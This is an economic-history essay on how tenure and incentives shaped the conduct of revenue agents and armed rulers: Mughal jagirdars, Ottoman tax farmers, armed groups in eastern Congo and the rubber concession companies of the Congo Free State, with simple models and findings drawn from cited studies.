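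This evidence does not isolate the effect of transferring jagirdars. Pressure on the peasants had also become excessive on the reserved lands, which had no jagirdars, though these lands make a poor comparison because the treasury commonly farmed them out. Bernier drew no distinction between officials, tax farmers and jagirdars when he described the oppression. Moreland inferred that the jagirs suffered more because their holders' tenures were so short and precarious, but he had no figures to show it. He also withdrew an earlier statistical argument about rising pressure on the peasants, because he had compared taxes collected at one date with taxes assessed at another.

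### Did the transfers ruin the empire?

Historians agree that the transfers happened. Irfan Habib, who first published *The Agrarian System of Mughal India* in 1963, later documented them with records from four localities in different regions. Moosvi notes in *Celebrating a Study of India's Agrarian History* that Habib's evidence shows no difference between the centre of the empire and its edges.

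Historians disagree about how much damage the transfers did. In Habib's view, the Mughal state took more from the peasants than they could bear for long. Peasants fled, cultivation shrank, local landholders armed themselves, and jagirs yielded less than their official value. As transfers became more frequent, jagirdars had even less time to do anything but extract revenue. Habib therefore treats the excessive tax demand as the deeper cause of the empire's decline, and short tenure as something that made the demand worse.

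Tapan Raychaudhuri replied that the evidence did not justify so harsh a picture as Habib's, and M. Athar Ali questioned both the degree of exploitation and the peasant revolts. J. F. Richards rejected the theory of an agrarian crisis altogether, although Moosvi thinks he relied more on assertion than on contrary evidence. Habib made two concessions in his 1999 edition. He warned that writers in every age contrast a grim present with a rosier past, which matters because he relied on such writers for the claim that things were getting worse. He also acknowledged that the rebels nowhere made relief for the peasants one of their aims, which counts against the theory that peasant distress lay behind the rebellions.

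Other explanations of the decline start with the court. Athar Ali argued that the emperor had appointed more officers than he had jagirs to give them. By his count, the number holding the higher ranks rose from 486 in 1658–1678 to 575 in 1679–1707, while the revenue available for jagirs was shrinking. Satish Chandra emphasised the factions that fought over what was left, and Karen Leonard emphasised the bankers who moved their credit from the emperor to regional powers. If these historians are right, frequent transfers may have been both a cause and a result of the decline, because an emperor who is short of jagirs has to move his officers around.

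Muzaffar Alam's study of Awadh and the Punjab in the first half of the eighteenth century poses the most serious challenge to the idea that jagirdars had stripped the country of its wealth. He found rising revenue figures and prosperous towns in both provinces. In his account, the jagir system failed because the emperor's orders assigning jagirs no longer took effect, and local landholders and minor officials kept much of the revenue. The governor of Awadh then built a lasting regional state, while the government of the Punjab collapsed. The prosperity Alam found is hard to explain if transferred jagirdars had ruined the land everywhere, though some of the rise in revenue might reflect higher assessments rather than more tax collected. Transfers probably did give jagirdars a reason to neglect their jagirs and extract as much as they could from them, but it is still unclear how much of the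 empire's decline this explains.

### From short farms to farms for life

Until late in the sixteenth century, Ottoman cavalrymen collected most farm taxes, usually in kind, and lived in the countryside that supported them. Then wars came to require large standing armies with firearms, and the government had to pay these soldiers in cash. Pamuk's *The Evolution Of Fiscal Institutions In The Ottoman Empire, 1500-1914* describes how the government gradually abandoned the cavalrymen's grants and auctioned the right to collect the taxes instead.

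A tax farmer could lose his farm before his contract ended, because he had to match any higher offer made during the term. Even a farmer confident of renewal had little reason to clear an irrigation channel, because his rivals would bid for the improved yield at the next auction and he would have to pay the treasury more to keep the farm. *Fiscal Crisis and Institutional Change in the Ottoman Empire and France* (Balla and Johnson 2009) reports that 10 percent of 206 contracts from 1535 to 1620 ended in less than a year. Four partnerships held the Salonica salt works in 1618 alone. A farmer could hardly count on finishing his term, although some contracts may have ended because the partners broke up.

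*The Malikane System in Ottoman Tax Law* (Şimşek 2022) quotes an early grant of a tax farm for life that describes the effects of short terms. The grant, from a court register in Konya, in central Anatolia, concerns villages around Damascus, Aleppo, Diyarbakir and other towns. According to the grant, some of these villages passed through several hands in a year. Nobody helped the peasants with seed when they needed it, so they borrowed from moneylenders and could not repay them out of their harvests. The holders, who expected to have a village for only a year or two, took everything they could, and most of the peasants scattered. This account is close to the speech Bernier wrote for the Mughal ruling class, but it comes from a government explaining its own policy. That government was about to raise a great deal of money by granting farms for life, so it had some reason to make the old system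 look bad.

Life tenure was meant to give the holder of a tax farm a self-interested reason to protect the peasants. Bidders competed over the first payment, which Şimşek puts at between two and ten times the average yearly profit. The treasury set the yearly instalments before the auction and promised not to raise them without the holder's consent, so he kept any increase in yield. He could also sell the farm, and so recover some of the value of improvements he would not live to enjoy. When he died, his son could take it over by matching the highest bid. If he levied unauthorised taxes, he could lose both the farm and his first payment.

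By the model's standards, this is a good contract. But Pamuk thinks life tenure actually served to let the government borrow, though people often justified it as a way to get tax farmers to care for the peasants. The government introduced it when it badly needed cash, during a long war against an alliance of the Habsburgs, Poles and Russians. The first payment was in effect a loan secured on future taxes.

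### What life tenure achieved

The treasury gained at first. Ursinus (2012), in *The Transformation of the Ottoman Fiscal Regime*, credits the life farms with helping to eliminate budget deficits, at least while the empire avoided major wars. According to Pamuk, the farms reduced revenue in the longer run because the state could not get them back when their holders died. Families concealed deaths or claimed that the dead man had already sold the farm. From 1705 sellers had to appear before the registrar or have a local official report the sale in writing, and a sale did not count if the seller died within forty days, but the state still recovered too few farms.

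The effect on the peasants is much less clear. The chief treasurer, Sarı Mehmed Pasha, complained that buyers oppressed the peasants to recover the purchase price, and that holders answered complaints by claiming that governors and judges had no right to interfere. His evidence is not neutral either, since the treasury wanted to raise the fixed yearly payments by half to pay for a war. Aydoğmuş and Kırmızıkuşak, in *A Game-Theoretical Analysis of Land Use in the Early Modern Ottoman Empire*, note that historians have mostly ignored the overexploitation of land within tax-farming contracts. The causal evidence on the effect of an agent's time horizon is better for armed groups in eastern Congo than for either empire.

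Debt could explain Sarı Mehmed Pasha's complaint, because a large first payment can push a long-term holder back towards quick returns if he borrowed to make it. Without debt, a man with a secure life farm should protect his taxpayers however much he paid for it, since a payment already made should not change what is most profitable afterwards. But financiers stood behind many of the bidders, and Pamuk reports that borrowers in Anatolian towns had earlier paid 10 to 20 percent a year. At 20 percent, the irrigation channel is worth exactly its cost of 100 to the holder, even if he stays for ever.

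The holder also has to trust that the state won't take the farm back. If he has a 4 percent chance of dying each year, the channel is worth 127 to him and he clears it. If there is also a separate 4 percent chance each year that the sultan will take back the farm, the channel's value drops to 97 and he leaves it alone. Ottoman holders had good reason to fear this. The government cancelled life farms in most provinces in the 1710s (in 1714 according to Balla and Johnson, in 1716 according to Şimşek) and restored them in 1717 on terms about 50 percent more expensive. In 1793, after failing to get a foreign loan, Sultan Selim III revoked them and went back to short contracts.

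Many life holders did not collect the taxes themselves. Winners of large contracts often divided them among subcontractors. In the eighteenth century, some 1,000 to 2,000 people in Istanbul shared control of the state's revenues, along with 5,000 to 10,000 in the provinces and countless contractors below them.

Subletting can bring the short horizon back. Suppose a holder in Istanbul auctions his farm for three years at a time. A collector who plans to sell the peasants' oxen gains 66 (100 less the 34 he loses in his own later years), so he can outbid an honest rival by up to that amount. The holder receives a higher rent now, but later rents fall by a total worth 146 today if he keeps the farm for ever. He therefore has a strong reason to forbid the sale, but from Istanbul he is as badly placed to detect it as the sultan was. How often this happened is uncertain. Balla and Johnson note that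 many of the sub-farmers were the same men who had held short farms before 1695, but that they now had longer tenures.

### Why rulers kept moving their agents

Rulers seldom gave districts away for life willingly, though the table might suggest that they should have, because an agent who stays long enough to care for a district also has time to take control of it. He gets to know its landholders, places his relatives in office and gathers armed men. Provincial holders of Ottoman life farms began to pass them on to their children, and some stopped sending revenue to Istanbul. Ali Pasha of Yanina, an Albanian lord and former bandit, took over at least a thousand revenue estates and conducted his own foreign policy until the government had him killed in 1822.

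The Ottoman government confiscated farms and removed local lords to regain control, which gave the remaining holders another reason to distrust their titles. French tax farmers were also insecure at first. Balla and Johnson report that 26 of the 68 largest French tax farms between 1598 and 1655 had their leases broken. After 1661 the farmers combined into what became the Company of General Farms. The king could not easily do without the company's capital, and its financiers lost the farms only once between 1681 and 1789. Ottoman inheritance law and religious trusts made it harder to pool money on that scale. The French company made the tax collectors' position secure, but that security is not evidence of how they treated taxpayers.

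Another drawback of frequent rotation is that power passes to whoever stays behind. In the Balkan district of Manastır, the Ottoman judge rarely served for more than a year, which kept him from building a power base. The landed families on the local council stayed for generations and already had one. They kept the lists of taxpayers because Istanbul no longer supplied adequate ones, and Ursinus remarks that the judge was well advised to use their local knowledge.

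The government could also use salaried collectors, as Pakistan's Punjab does for its property tax today. The Ottomans did so for some revenues, but salaried officials need supervision, and tax farming was attractive because it needed less.

Longer terms also have little effect on an agent who wants to leave. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith wrote that the servants of the East India Company, the British trading company then taking over Bengal, hoped to go home with a fortune as soon as they could. He said that the day after such a man had left with his money, he would not care if an earthquake swallowed the whole country. Smith blamed their situation, not their characters. Appointing them for life would have changed little, because they would still have planned only as far as their departure.

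Some villagers in Manastır had a different kind of protection. Local magnates there advanced the villages' taxes to the government and recovered the money at the end of the year. Ursinus quotes a contract in which the people of one village dismissed their agent, appointed Rüstem Bey instead for a thousand piastres a year, and kept the right to revoke the agreement. An agent whom the taxpayers can dismiss has a reason to treat them decently even if his term is only a year. It is doubtful how freely these villagers chose, however, because Rüstem Bey was one of the biggest landowners in the district and at times deputy governor of Rumeli, the province that included it.

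## Armed groups in eastern Congo: what a lasting stake in a territory does

Armed groups took over much of the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo during the war that began in 1998. Unlike district holders under the Mughal emperors and Ottoman sultans, they had no ruler deciding what territory they held and on what terms. A group seized a village and lived off it for as long as it could stay. No principal designed its reward, so the case isolates the effect of a stake in local income on how armed men treat the people they control.

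Some of these groups governed in detail, while others came at night, took what they could carry and left. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) describes one of the governing groups, which in 2017 had 2,377 fighters and administrators and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages. It counted the population to collect a monthly poll tax, issued mining permits, and charged businesses 10 percent of their turnover, a rate it chose to compete with the Congolese state's. Its legal system penalised theft, sexual offences and tax evasion.

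### Bandits who stay

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, based his explanation of this difference on China in the 1920s, when warlords ruled much of the country. One warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his territory heavily but suppressed bandits and defeated the army of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people there apparently preferred Feng to the roving bandits, and Olson wondered why they would prefer a thief who stayed to one who moved on.

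His answer was that a roving bandit takes everything he can, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect this produce very little, which leaves little to steal. A stationary bandit controls a territory, keeps other thieves out, and can collect again next year. He takes only part of what people produce, so that they have a reason to go on producing. He forbids others to kill or maim them, since each of them pays him tax, and he will even provide public goods if they raise taxable income enough. This stake in what the territory produces is what Olson meant by an encompassing interest. He thought that governments of large populations normally began this way, through the self-interest of whoever could organise the most violence.

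The bandit restrains himself only as long as he expects to stay. A ruler who expects to rule only briefly gains by seizing his subjects' property, just as a short-term Mughal or Ottoman revenue holder gained by selling the peasants' oxen, and a ruler with no future behaves like a roving bandit. Olson thought this was why subjects could sincerely wish their king a long life, and that it helped explain why hereditary rule was so common even though a king's son is almost never the most talented candidate.

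### How much a secure ruler takes

McGuire and Olson formalized the argument in 1996, and a simple version shows how far the restraint goes. Suppose the people of a territory produce 1 when untaxed and 1 − t when a ruler takes a fraction t of their output. His revenue is t(1 − t), which is greatest at t = 1/2. He stops there because a higher rate would shrink output so much that he would collect less. Unlike the manager in the earlier farm example, whose share the owner chose, the ruler chooses his own.

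Now suppose that the ruling group also earns a share s of the income that people keep after tax, perhaps because its members farm or trade. Its total income is

t(1 − t) + s(1 − t)²,

and the best tax rate for the group is

t = (1 − 2s)/(2(1 − s)).

The rate reaches zero at s = 1/2 and stays there for any larger share.

| Ruling group's share of market income, s | Tax rate | Output | Ruling group's income | Everyone else's income |
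|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2/5 | 1/6 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The ruling group ends up with half of output in every row, but output doubles from the top row to the bottom. A zero rate means the group takes nothing for itself, though it might still tax to pay for roads or courts. Olson used this reasoning to argue that a purely selfish majority in a democracy would take less in taxes than an autocrat, because its members earn much of the country's income in the market and lose some of it when taxes discourage production.

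The same arithmetic limits what a ruler will spend on the territory. A ruler who receives half of output also receives only half of any increase in it, so a road that costs him 100 pays for itself only if it raises output by at least 200. He will not build one that raises output by 150, even though he and the inhabitants together would gain 50. In general, a ruler spends on public goods until the last unit of spending raises output by the reciprocal of his share, which is 2 if he receives half and 3 if he receives a third.

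Olson estimated that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 percent of the country's earning capacity. By this rule, a group with so small a stake has reason to keep seeking favours until society loses about a hundred times what the group gains.

### Coltan at the mine, gold in the village

Few statistics exist on armed groups, so Sánchez de la Sierra collected his own data. Ten surveyors reconstructed the year-by-year history of 239 villages and their 411 mining sites, starting from 1995. In each village, they spent a week training local people who knew its past to compile a record. They also interviewed six to eight randomly chosen households in private, then held a day-long meeting to compare the accounts.

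Sánchez de la Sierra used two sudden price rises to study what makes armed men settle. In 2000, Sony announced that its PlayStation 2 would go on sale for Christmas. The console used coltan, an ore that people in eastern Congo dig by hand, and processing firms rushed to buy it. The price rose from $90 to $590 per kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006 as investors sought a safe asset, and by 2012 it had reached up to six times its earlier level. Sánchez de la Sierra used American prices in his main analysis because armed groups in Congo could affect local prices.

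Coltan is easier for an outsider to see than gold. A miner produces about 20 kilograms of coltan a day, and porters carry it out on foot in bags weighing up to 75 kilograms, so armed men can block the path and tax every bag. A gold miner finds a few grams a day and can hide or swallow them. Armed men have no practical way to tax his output, but they can charge him for permission to work, or tax the village where his family lives and spends the money.

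When the price of coltan rose, armed groups settled at the coltan mines, taxed the ore as it left and protected the mines, mainly near airstrips from which traders could fly the ore out. When the price of gold rose, they settled in the villages instead. Sánchez de la Sierra found that doubling the US coltan price raised an index of taxation, armed control and protection at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations. Doubling the gold price raised a similar index of control and protection in the villages by 0.33 standard deviations.

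Higher gold prices also led groups to tax food markets and set up tax administrations. When coltan prices rose, however, groups dismantled the administrations they had in villages attached to coltan mines. Their interest was therefore less encompassing than Olson's term suggests. They focused on income they could see and collect, which was often only part of what the inhabitants earned. Similarly, the principals in the earlier cases could reward only what they could measure.

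Valuable places also attract rivals. The share of coltan municipalities that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with 25 points for gold municipalities. A price rise makes staying in a place more profitable, but it can also make staying less likely. So although the study shows that armed groups settle where there is more to tax, it cannot show whether expecting to stay longer makes them behave better.

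### Were the villagers better off?

To measure household welfare, Sánchez de la Sierra used cattle purchases, weddings (which are expensive because of the bride price) and the number of people moving into the village. A combined index was 0.24 standard deviations higher when a militia ruled the village and 0.32 higher when Congolese army soldiers did, usually through illegal protection rackets of their own. Groups that served foreign ethnic interests brought no improvement.

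Armed groups may choose villages that are already doing well. To deal with this, he also used a 2003 peace agreement that led many groups to withdraw, and compared the villages they left with villages that no group had controlled. By this method, militia rule raised the index by 0.71 standard deviations, while rule by the main foreign-backed group had no clear effect. Both estimates compare armed rule with having no stationary bandit, which in eastern Congo often meant being open to raids and seldom meant having a working government.

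Sánchez de la Sierra's explanation is that militias and the army cared somewhat about the population, while external groups did not. His data fit this only partly. The gains came from regional militias, which households considered legitimate in only 20 percent of cases. Villagers had formed village militias to protect themselves, and households considered these legitimate in 75 percent of cases, but they produced no significant gain. He suggests that they were too weak to offer much protection, and that outside groups had created some of them. An armed group's ability to keep raiders out may have mattered more to villagers than whether it cared about them.

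The index may also miss much of the coercion. The armed groups in the survey replaced the traditional chief in 55 percent of cases, and in 17 percent they conducted witch-hunts against spiritual leaders who opposed them. Data on cattle and weddings would not directly capture either. Newcomers may have arrived because other places were worse. The household data cover only people still living in the village at the time of the survey, so they omit families that had fled or died.

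### When an army took away the tax

A military operation in 2009 is a better test of the time horizon. In *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2024) studied its effect on the FDLR, a Rwandan armed group whose founders included soldiers and militiamen responsible for the 1994 genocide. FDLR units had been settled in Basile, a remote chiefdom of about 3,100 square kilometres, since 2005. They collected poll taxes in 94 percent of the villages they held and road tolls in 83 percent, and took about $65 a year from each household. They also ran courts. Attacks by any armed group were half as common in these villages as elsewhere.

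In March 2009 the Congolese army and the United Nations launched Operation Kimia II, with about 30,000 soldiers against at most 4,000 FDLR fighters. The FDLR left the villages of Basile without a fight and moved into the forest nearby. It could no longer tax the villages and so lost its long-term stake in them, but the army was too thinly spread to stop it from raiding them.

The Congolese government launched the operation as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in another province, so it was probably not reacting to a change in Basile. The FDLR was foreign and had weak ties to the villagers, so affection for them is unlikely to explain its earlier restraint.

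Henn and colleagues compared villages that the FDLR had controlled in 2008 with other villages, before and after the operation. They left out one district where a later reorganisation of the army had let other FDLR units in.

| Outcome in the villages the FDLR had ruled | Before the operation | Change relative to other villages |
|---|---|---|
| FDLR attack during the year | 7% | +24 points |
| FDLR attack in order to pillage | 4% | +22 points |
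| FDLR attack in order to punish | 2% | +4 points |
| Kidnapping in the village | 6% | +23 points |
| Plunder in the village | 7% | +20 points |
| Rape in the village | 4% | +12 points |
| Household's yearly payments to armed men, including stolen goods | $68 | −$24 |

Killings showed no clear change. Raids remained more common for four or five years, until the army had consolidated control of the area and the FDLR units had moved away.

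Richer households were more likely than others to suffer the new attacks, but households connected to the state or the village chief were not, so the fighters had not simply turned against people who had sided with the army. The FDLR kept informants in the villages to find out who owned what. Raids typically took place at night and lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and the raiders often forced villagers to carry the stolen goods. Researchers later interviewed 22 of the fighters, who described 51 attacks and gave pillage as the motive for 42 of them.

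Attacks rose only in villages where the FDLR no longer collected taxes regularly, which suggests that the fighters' need to replace lost income does not alone explain the raids. *On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, quotes a former member of an armed group on the logic: "the bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it".

Henn and colleagues estimate that a single pillage brought in about $5,465, while taxing a village brought in about $1,490 a month. If one pillage would end a group's tax income from a village, a group that expects to stay for four months or more would earn more by not pillaging. The threshold rises to about eighteen months if a pillage would reduce the tax by only a fifth. The FDLR had held villages in Basile for up to four years, so its restraint makes sense under either assumption.

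The main weakness is that the FDLR had ruled only about 18 of the 193 villages in the comparison, and nearly all of those were in a single chiefdom, so anything else that happened there after 2009 could affect the result. The data also rely on villagers' memories. But a separate public record of violent events shows the same pattern, and attacks by other armed groups in the area did not rise. Including the omitted district reduces the increase in attacks from 24 points to 18, which is still substantial. The evidence that a shorter time horizon led these fighters to plunder is therefore fairly strong, though it comes from one group and one operation.

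### Security without goodwill

People in Basile paid armed men about a third less after the operation. Army officers collected an informal tax of their own, but it was lower than the FDLR's, and the value of stolen goods did not make up the difference. However, villagers faced far more kidnapping, plunder and rape. Stationary rule had cost them more money but had benefited them by keeping violence down.

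The fighters' restraint did not become loyalty to the villagers. Some victims had lived beside their attackers for years and knew them by name. Even before 2009, while the FDLR was protecting the villages it taxed, it pillaged villages it did not control. A stake in one village's income gives an armed group no reason to spare the next one, which is the usual spillover problem with local rewards.

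Even a perfectly secure ruler takes much more than is good for the inhabitants. Suppose the inhabitants bear the effort cost a²/2 from the basic model, so that they produce 1 − t at tax rate t. Without a ruler or bandits, their surplus after the cost of effort would be 0.5. At a tax rate of one half, it is 0.125, which is three quarters less. The ruler gets 0.25, and the remaining 0.125 is lost because people work less. The inhabitants are still better off than under bandits who take everything.

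The FDLR took much less than half. Henn and colleagues put its taxes at roughly 7 to 11 percent of income, although they had to estimate income from rough assumptions about gold mining. Perhaps villagers could hide income or move away more easily than the model assumes. If production falls faster as the tax rises, the ruler's best rate is lower.

### Objections to Olson

Olson disagreed with writers who call autocracies "predatory states", arguing that a settled ruler is less like a wolf hunting elk than like a rancher who waters and protects his cattle. This describes the incentives fairly, and the raids in Basile show how much the difference matters. But a rancher keeps cattle for his own benefit, and Olson accepted that an autocrat will extract as much as he can, often to spend on armies, prestige and conquest.

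Others, including the economists Yoram Barzel and Douglass North, explained the origin of governments at least partly through voluntary contracts. Olson replied that nobody had found a large society that established order by agreement, and that rulers like to claim that their subjects want them. He thought small groups could establish order this way because each member gains enough from order to help maintain it.

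Basile offers some support for the contract view. The chiefs of several villages there asked the FDLR's leaders for protection, and the FDLR sent five or six fighters to each village. But the FDLR was also raiding villages it did not control, so the chiefs were partly hiring it for protection against its own raids. Sánchez de la Sierra takes a middle position, arguing that where armed groups grow out of popular mobilisation, both consent and organised crime can help create a state.

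Olson thought his model was too optimistic about autocrats. A ruler may promise never to confiscate property, but no court can hold him to it, and his subjects know that he might lose power or die without an heir. They therefore invest less than they would if they trusted him, even while he behaves well. Olson argued that lasting protection of property requires institutions that can restrain the ruler, and that a lasting democracy needs the same institutions.

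His theory implies that an army that drives out a stationary bandit but cannot protect the villages afterwards may create a roving one. The peace agreement of 2003 avoided this by offering armed groups places in the national army. Henn and colleagues found that the groups that signed gave up most of their villages within three years, with no rise in violence there. But many new armed groups formed in the following years, and mutinies multiplied. People may have learned from the agreement that taking up arms was a way to get a government post. Henn and colleagues think that leaving rebels alone does the least harm when nobody is challenging the rebels' control and the state is weak.

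Inhabitants can also fight back. In 2011, after the FDLR's violence became unbearable, people in eastern Congo formed a militia called Raia Mutomboki, or "Outraged Citizens", according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Social Origins of Militias* (2024). By 2013 it controlled 95 percent of Shabunda, the district that Henn and colleagues left out of their main comparison.

People can resist a ruler without weapons by producing less when he takes more. In the model, this is the only reason he stops at one half. If he can force them to keep producing, as the rubber companies did in the colonial Congo, output stays at 1 and his revenue equals his share, t. His most profitable rate is then the one that leaves the inhabitants barely able to work.

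## Rubber concessions in the Congo Free State: pay by yield with power over the inhabitants

Rubber companies had power over the inhabitants of the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium held as his personal colony from 1885 to 1908. In *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, Lowes and Montero (2021) studied how the two largest companies that dealt only in rubber, Abir and Anversoise, worked and what the areas are like a century later.

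Leopold, the principal, had to show that a state existed in the territory to keep his rights to it, and by 1890 this had cost him almost his entire inheritance. Then the invention of the pneumatic tyre raised demand for rubber. In 1891 and 1892 he declared all land and raw materials in the Congo state property, and he gave Abir and Anversoise the sole right to exploit the forests of two river basins in the north.

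### Who gained from a kilo of rubber

The state took 2 percent of the companies' profits, and Leopold was a majority shareholder in both. *The end of red rubber* (Harms, 1975) adds that the state also received dividends from Abir and half a franc for every kilo the company exported. Leopold's income therefore rose with the amount of rubber exported.

The companies earned far more per kilo. Lowes and Montero put the price of rubber at 6.20 francs per kilo in 1894 and over 10 francs in 1898, while a kilo cost the companies about 1.35 francs in the Congo. In one financial year, Abir's net profit was more than twelve times the capital its founders had invested.

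Each company placed one or two European agents at a post in the forest and tied their pay to how much rubber they produced. An agent counted the adult men in the surrounding villages and set a quota, usually about 4 kilos of dried rubber per man every two weeks. The company called this a tax. The villages also had to supply the post with food.

The agent relied on armed sentries to collect the rubber. A new post had 25 to 80 sentries with rifles, and another 65 to 100 with older guns lived in the villages. The companies recruited sentries from other parts of the Congo because outsiders were more willing to hurt the villagers. The head sentry in a village, the kapita, gathered eight to ten bodyguards and humiliated respected men, making the heads of lineages carry soil and rubbish alongside slaves. Some sentries took over settling disputes, and some took the headmen's wives and daughters.

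The companies held chiefs responsible for their villages' quotas. The records of one post show 44 chiefs in prison in July 1902. The companies replaced or killed chiefs who refused to cooperate. A villager who fell short might be imprisoned, whipped, burned or killed, or the sentries might hold his family hostage until he delivered. The system that paid dividends and commissions in Europe thus relied almost entirely on punishment to motivate chiefs and villagers.

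To prevent waste, the companies also checked the sentries' use of ammunition by requiring a human hand for every bullet used. But a hand didn't prove that the bullet had killed anyone, so a sentry who had missed could make up the count by mutilating a living person. One witness told Roger Casement, the British consul whose *Correspondence and Report from His Majesty's Consul at Boma* (1904) exposed the abuses, that sentries cut off the hands of the witness's mother while she was still alive and beheaded her two days later.

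### Why force was cheaper than pay

An employer whose workers can leave has to offer better terms to get more work out of them, but one who can use force can instead make refusing worse. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, 2011) models this choice. A simpler calculation shows how it applies to rubber.

Suppose that two weeks on his own fields are worth u to a villager, and that collecting q kilos of rubber costs him effort c(q). The agent pays him w if he delivers and does him harm v if he refuses. He will deliver if w − c(q) is at least u − v, which means that

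w + v ≥ u + c(q).

The agent can use pay, threatened harm or both, but together they must cover what the man gives up, u, and the effort of gathering q kilos of rubber, c(q). Suppose u is 3, rubber sells for 4 a kilo, and c(q) is q²/2 while vines are plentiful and q² once they are scarce.

| Vines | Quota | Pay and threat needed | Company's gain if it has to pay | Company's gain if it only threatens |
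|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 2 kilos | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Plentiful | 4 kilos | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| Scarce | 2 kilos | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Scarce | 4 kilos | 19 | −3 | 16 |

The last column leaves out the cost of the sentries. That cost was probably small per villager, since one armed man can frighten a whole village, while wages must be paid to every worker. The state also lent its own soldiers, the Force Publique, whenever the sentries met resistance.

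A company that had to pay the villagers would halve its quota when the vines became scarce, because it would lose money on 4 kilos. A company that only threatens them still gains as much from 4 kilos as before, because the villagers bear the extra effort. It has no reason to reduce the quota, though it must threaten them with 19 instead of 11. Something like this happened around Baringa, in Abir's concession, where men eventually spent about 10 of every 14 days in the forest. If a man can't find enough rubber at all, the sentries punish him without getting any more of it.

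Threats of punishment are less effective when villagers can run away. If the sentries catch only half of those who refuse, they have to threaten twice the harm to get the same amount of rubber. The companies therefore tried to stop people from moving. They used village censuses to keep track of men and held chiefs responsible for the quotas of anyone who left. This worsened the villagers' alternatives to gathering rubber without additional violence, although the chiefs complied because of violence.

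Paying the European agent for rubber gave him a reason to use his power over the villagers. He earned more when quotas rose, and their hunger and injuries did not reduce his pay. A lower commission would have weakened that incentive, but the villagers would still have had no way to refuse.

### The vines and the people

Most of the rubber came from *Landolphia*, a delicate vine that collectors easily damaged. It was the only abundant plant in the region that gave high-quality rubber, according to *The legacy of Rubber* (2026), which also notes that few records of how much people collected have survived. According to Lowes and Montero's *Web Appendix for Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (2021), Abir's output had fallen by more than half by 1904 and kept falling. The state took back both concessions in 1906. By 1910 so few vines remained in the region that harvesting them was illegal.

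Harms found that Abir's system had already broken down by 1906, when serious debate about the Congo was only beginning in Europe. Abir had designed the system to raise output continually, so it exhausted one area after another. Once the exhausted areas merged, the company lost control of the territory and production fell sharply. Harms also found that attempts at reform had little effect, though many people credited European reformers with ending the concession companies.

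The companies' long leases did not prevent this. Abir's contract ran for 30 years and Anversoise's for 50, and neither company had to share its vines with competitors. But the agents held no lease, and their pay depended on current output. Waiting may not have been in the companies' interest either. Lowes and Montero point out that wild rubber hardly renewed itself in the short run and that plantations in other countries were about to compete with it.

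Suppose that a vine yields one kilo of rubber and does not grow back. If the company sells that kilo now at 10 francs, it earns 8.65 francs after costs. If a franc next year is worth 0.9 francs today, as in the earlier example of the irrigation channel, the company would gain by waiting ten years only if the price then exceeded about 26 francs. Rubber sold for 13.5 francs in Antwerp around 1906, and its price fell sharply after 1910 as plantation rubber reached the market. A vine that survived careful tapping would yield again and might be worth protecting. But even an owner with a long horizon has little reason to spare something that grows back slowly and will soon lose its value.

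The inhabitants suffered far more than the rubber business did. Men collecting rubber in the forest could not tend their fields, and sentries raided the livestock. Harvests failed, and hungry people were more likely to die of sleeping sickness, which was spreading at the time. The historians Jan Vansina and Adam Hochschild estimate that 10 million people, about half of the Congo's population, died between 1880 and 1920. Because this estimate covers the whole territory over forty years, it does not show how many people Abir and Anversoise killed. It is also very uncertain, since nobody had counted the population beforehand.

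Leopold wanted revenue and gave the villagers' welfare little or no weight, so by his values rubber delivered was a good measure for the companies to use, with little distortion. The Free State objected to the violence in principle but allowed and encouraged it in practice. A better measure of rubber income would only have made the system more efficient at getting rubber. Before better measurement could help the inhabitants, someone would have had to make Leopold care about them or give them some power over him.

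Replacing the principal did not quickly change the methods either. *After Red Rubber*, a study of Belgian rule from 1908 to 1914, examines three incidents in the forests of the Aruwimi District, including violence by a concession company. The new government had promised to curb "excessive" brutality, and its officials argued over how much force was legitimate and who could use it. But violence remained central to everyday colonial rule, even as the wild rubber ran out.

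### A comparison across the old borders

Simply comparing the concessions with the rest of the Congo can't show what effect they had, because poverty may attract exploitation as well as result from it. Lowes and Montero get around this by using the way the companies' borders were drawn. Europeans knew little about the interior in 1892, so the contracts defined the concessions by river basins. The borders did not follow those of ethnic groups, and they do not match political borders today. Land just inside the borders is similar to land just outside in rainfall, soil, altitude and suitability for malaria. The available data on earlier population density and exposure to the slave trade show no clear jump at the border, though they cover only some of the ethnic groups.

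Lowes and Montero used household surveys from 2007 and 2014 to estimate how much outcomes change at the border, allowing for gradual trends on each side. These are the results for people living within 100 kilometres of the border.

| Outcome | Difference just inside the old concessions | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Years of education | −1.4 | 5.1 |
| Able to read at least part of a sentence | −15 percentage points | 47% |
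| Household wealth, on a scale from 1 to 5 | −0.7 | 2.0 |
| Women's height for their age | −9 percentile points | 26th percentile |
| Children's height for their age | −9 percentile points | 25th percentile |

By another measure of wealth, households inside the old concessions are about 26 percent poorer than those outside. Younger people inside are not catching up with people of the same age outside, and population density is about a quarter lower. These differences are large given that the companies operated for only 14 years, more than a century ago.

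River basins might differ from their surroundings for reasons unrelated to rubber, so Lowes and Montero ran the same comparison on the country's other major basins, and most showed smaller differences. They also found no sign that the later Belgian government or missionaries had invested less inside the old borders. Migration is harder to rule out, because many people probably fled during the rubber years and no data exist on how many did or who they were. Still, it would take a great deal of selective migration to explain the differences fully.

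Most of the Congo suffered some form of violent colonial extraction, including the land outside the concessions, so the study measures the effect of more extraction. Lowes and Montero think the effect compared with no extraction would be larger. The study also cannot separate the effects of monopoly, armed sentries, the takeover of chiefs' authority and pay by yield, because they all occurred together on the same side of the concession border. Isolating the effect of the agents' commissions would require a similar concession whose agents had the same guns but earned a flat salary.

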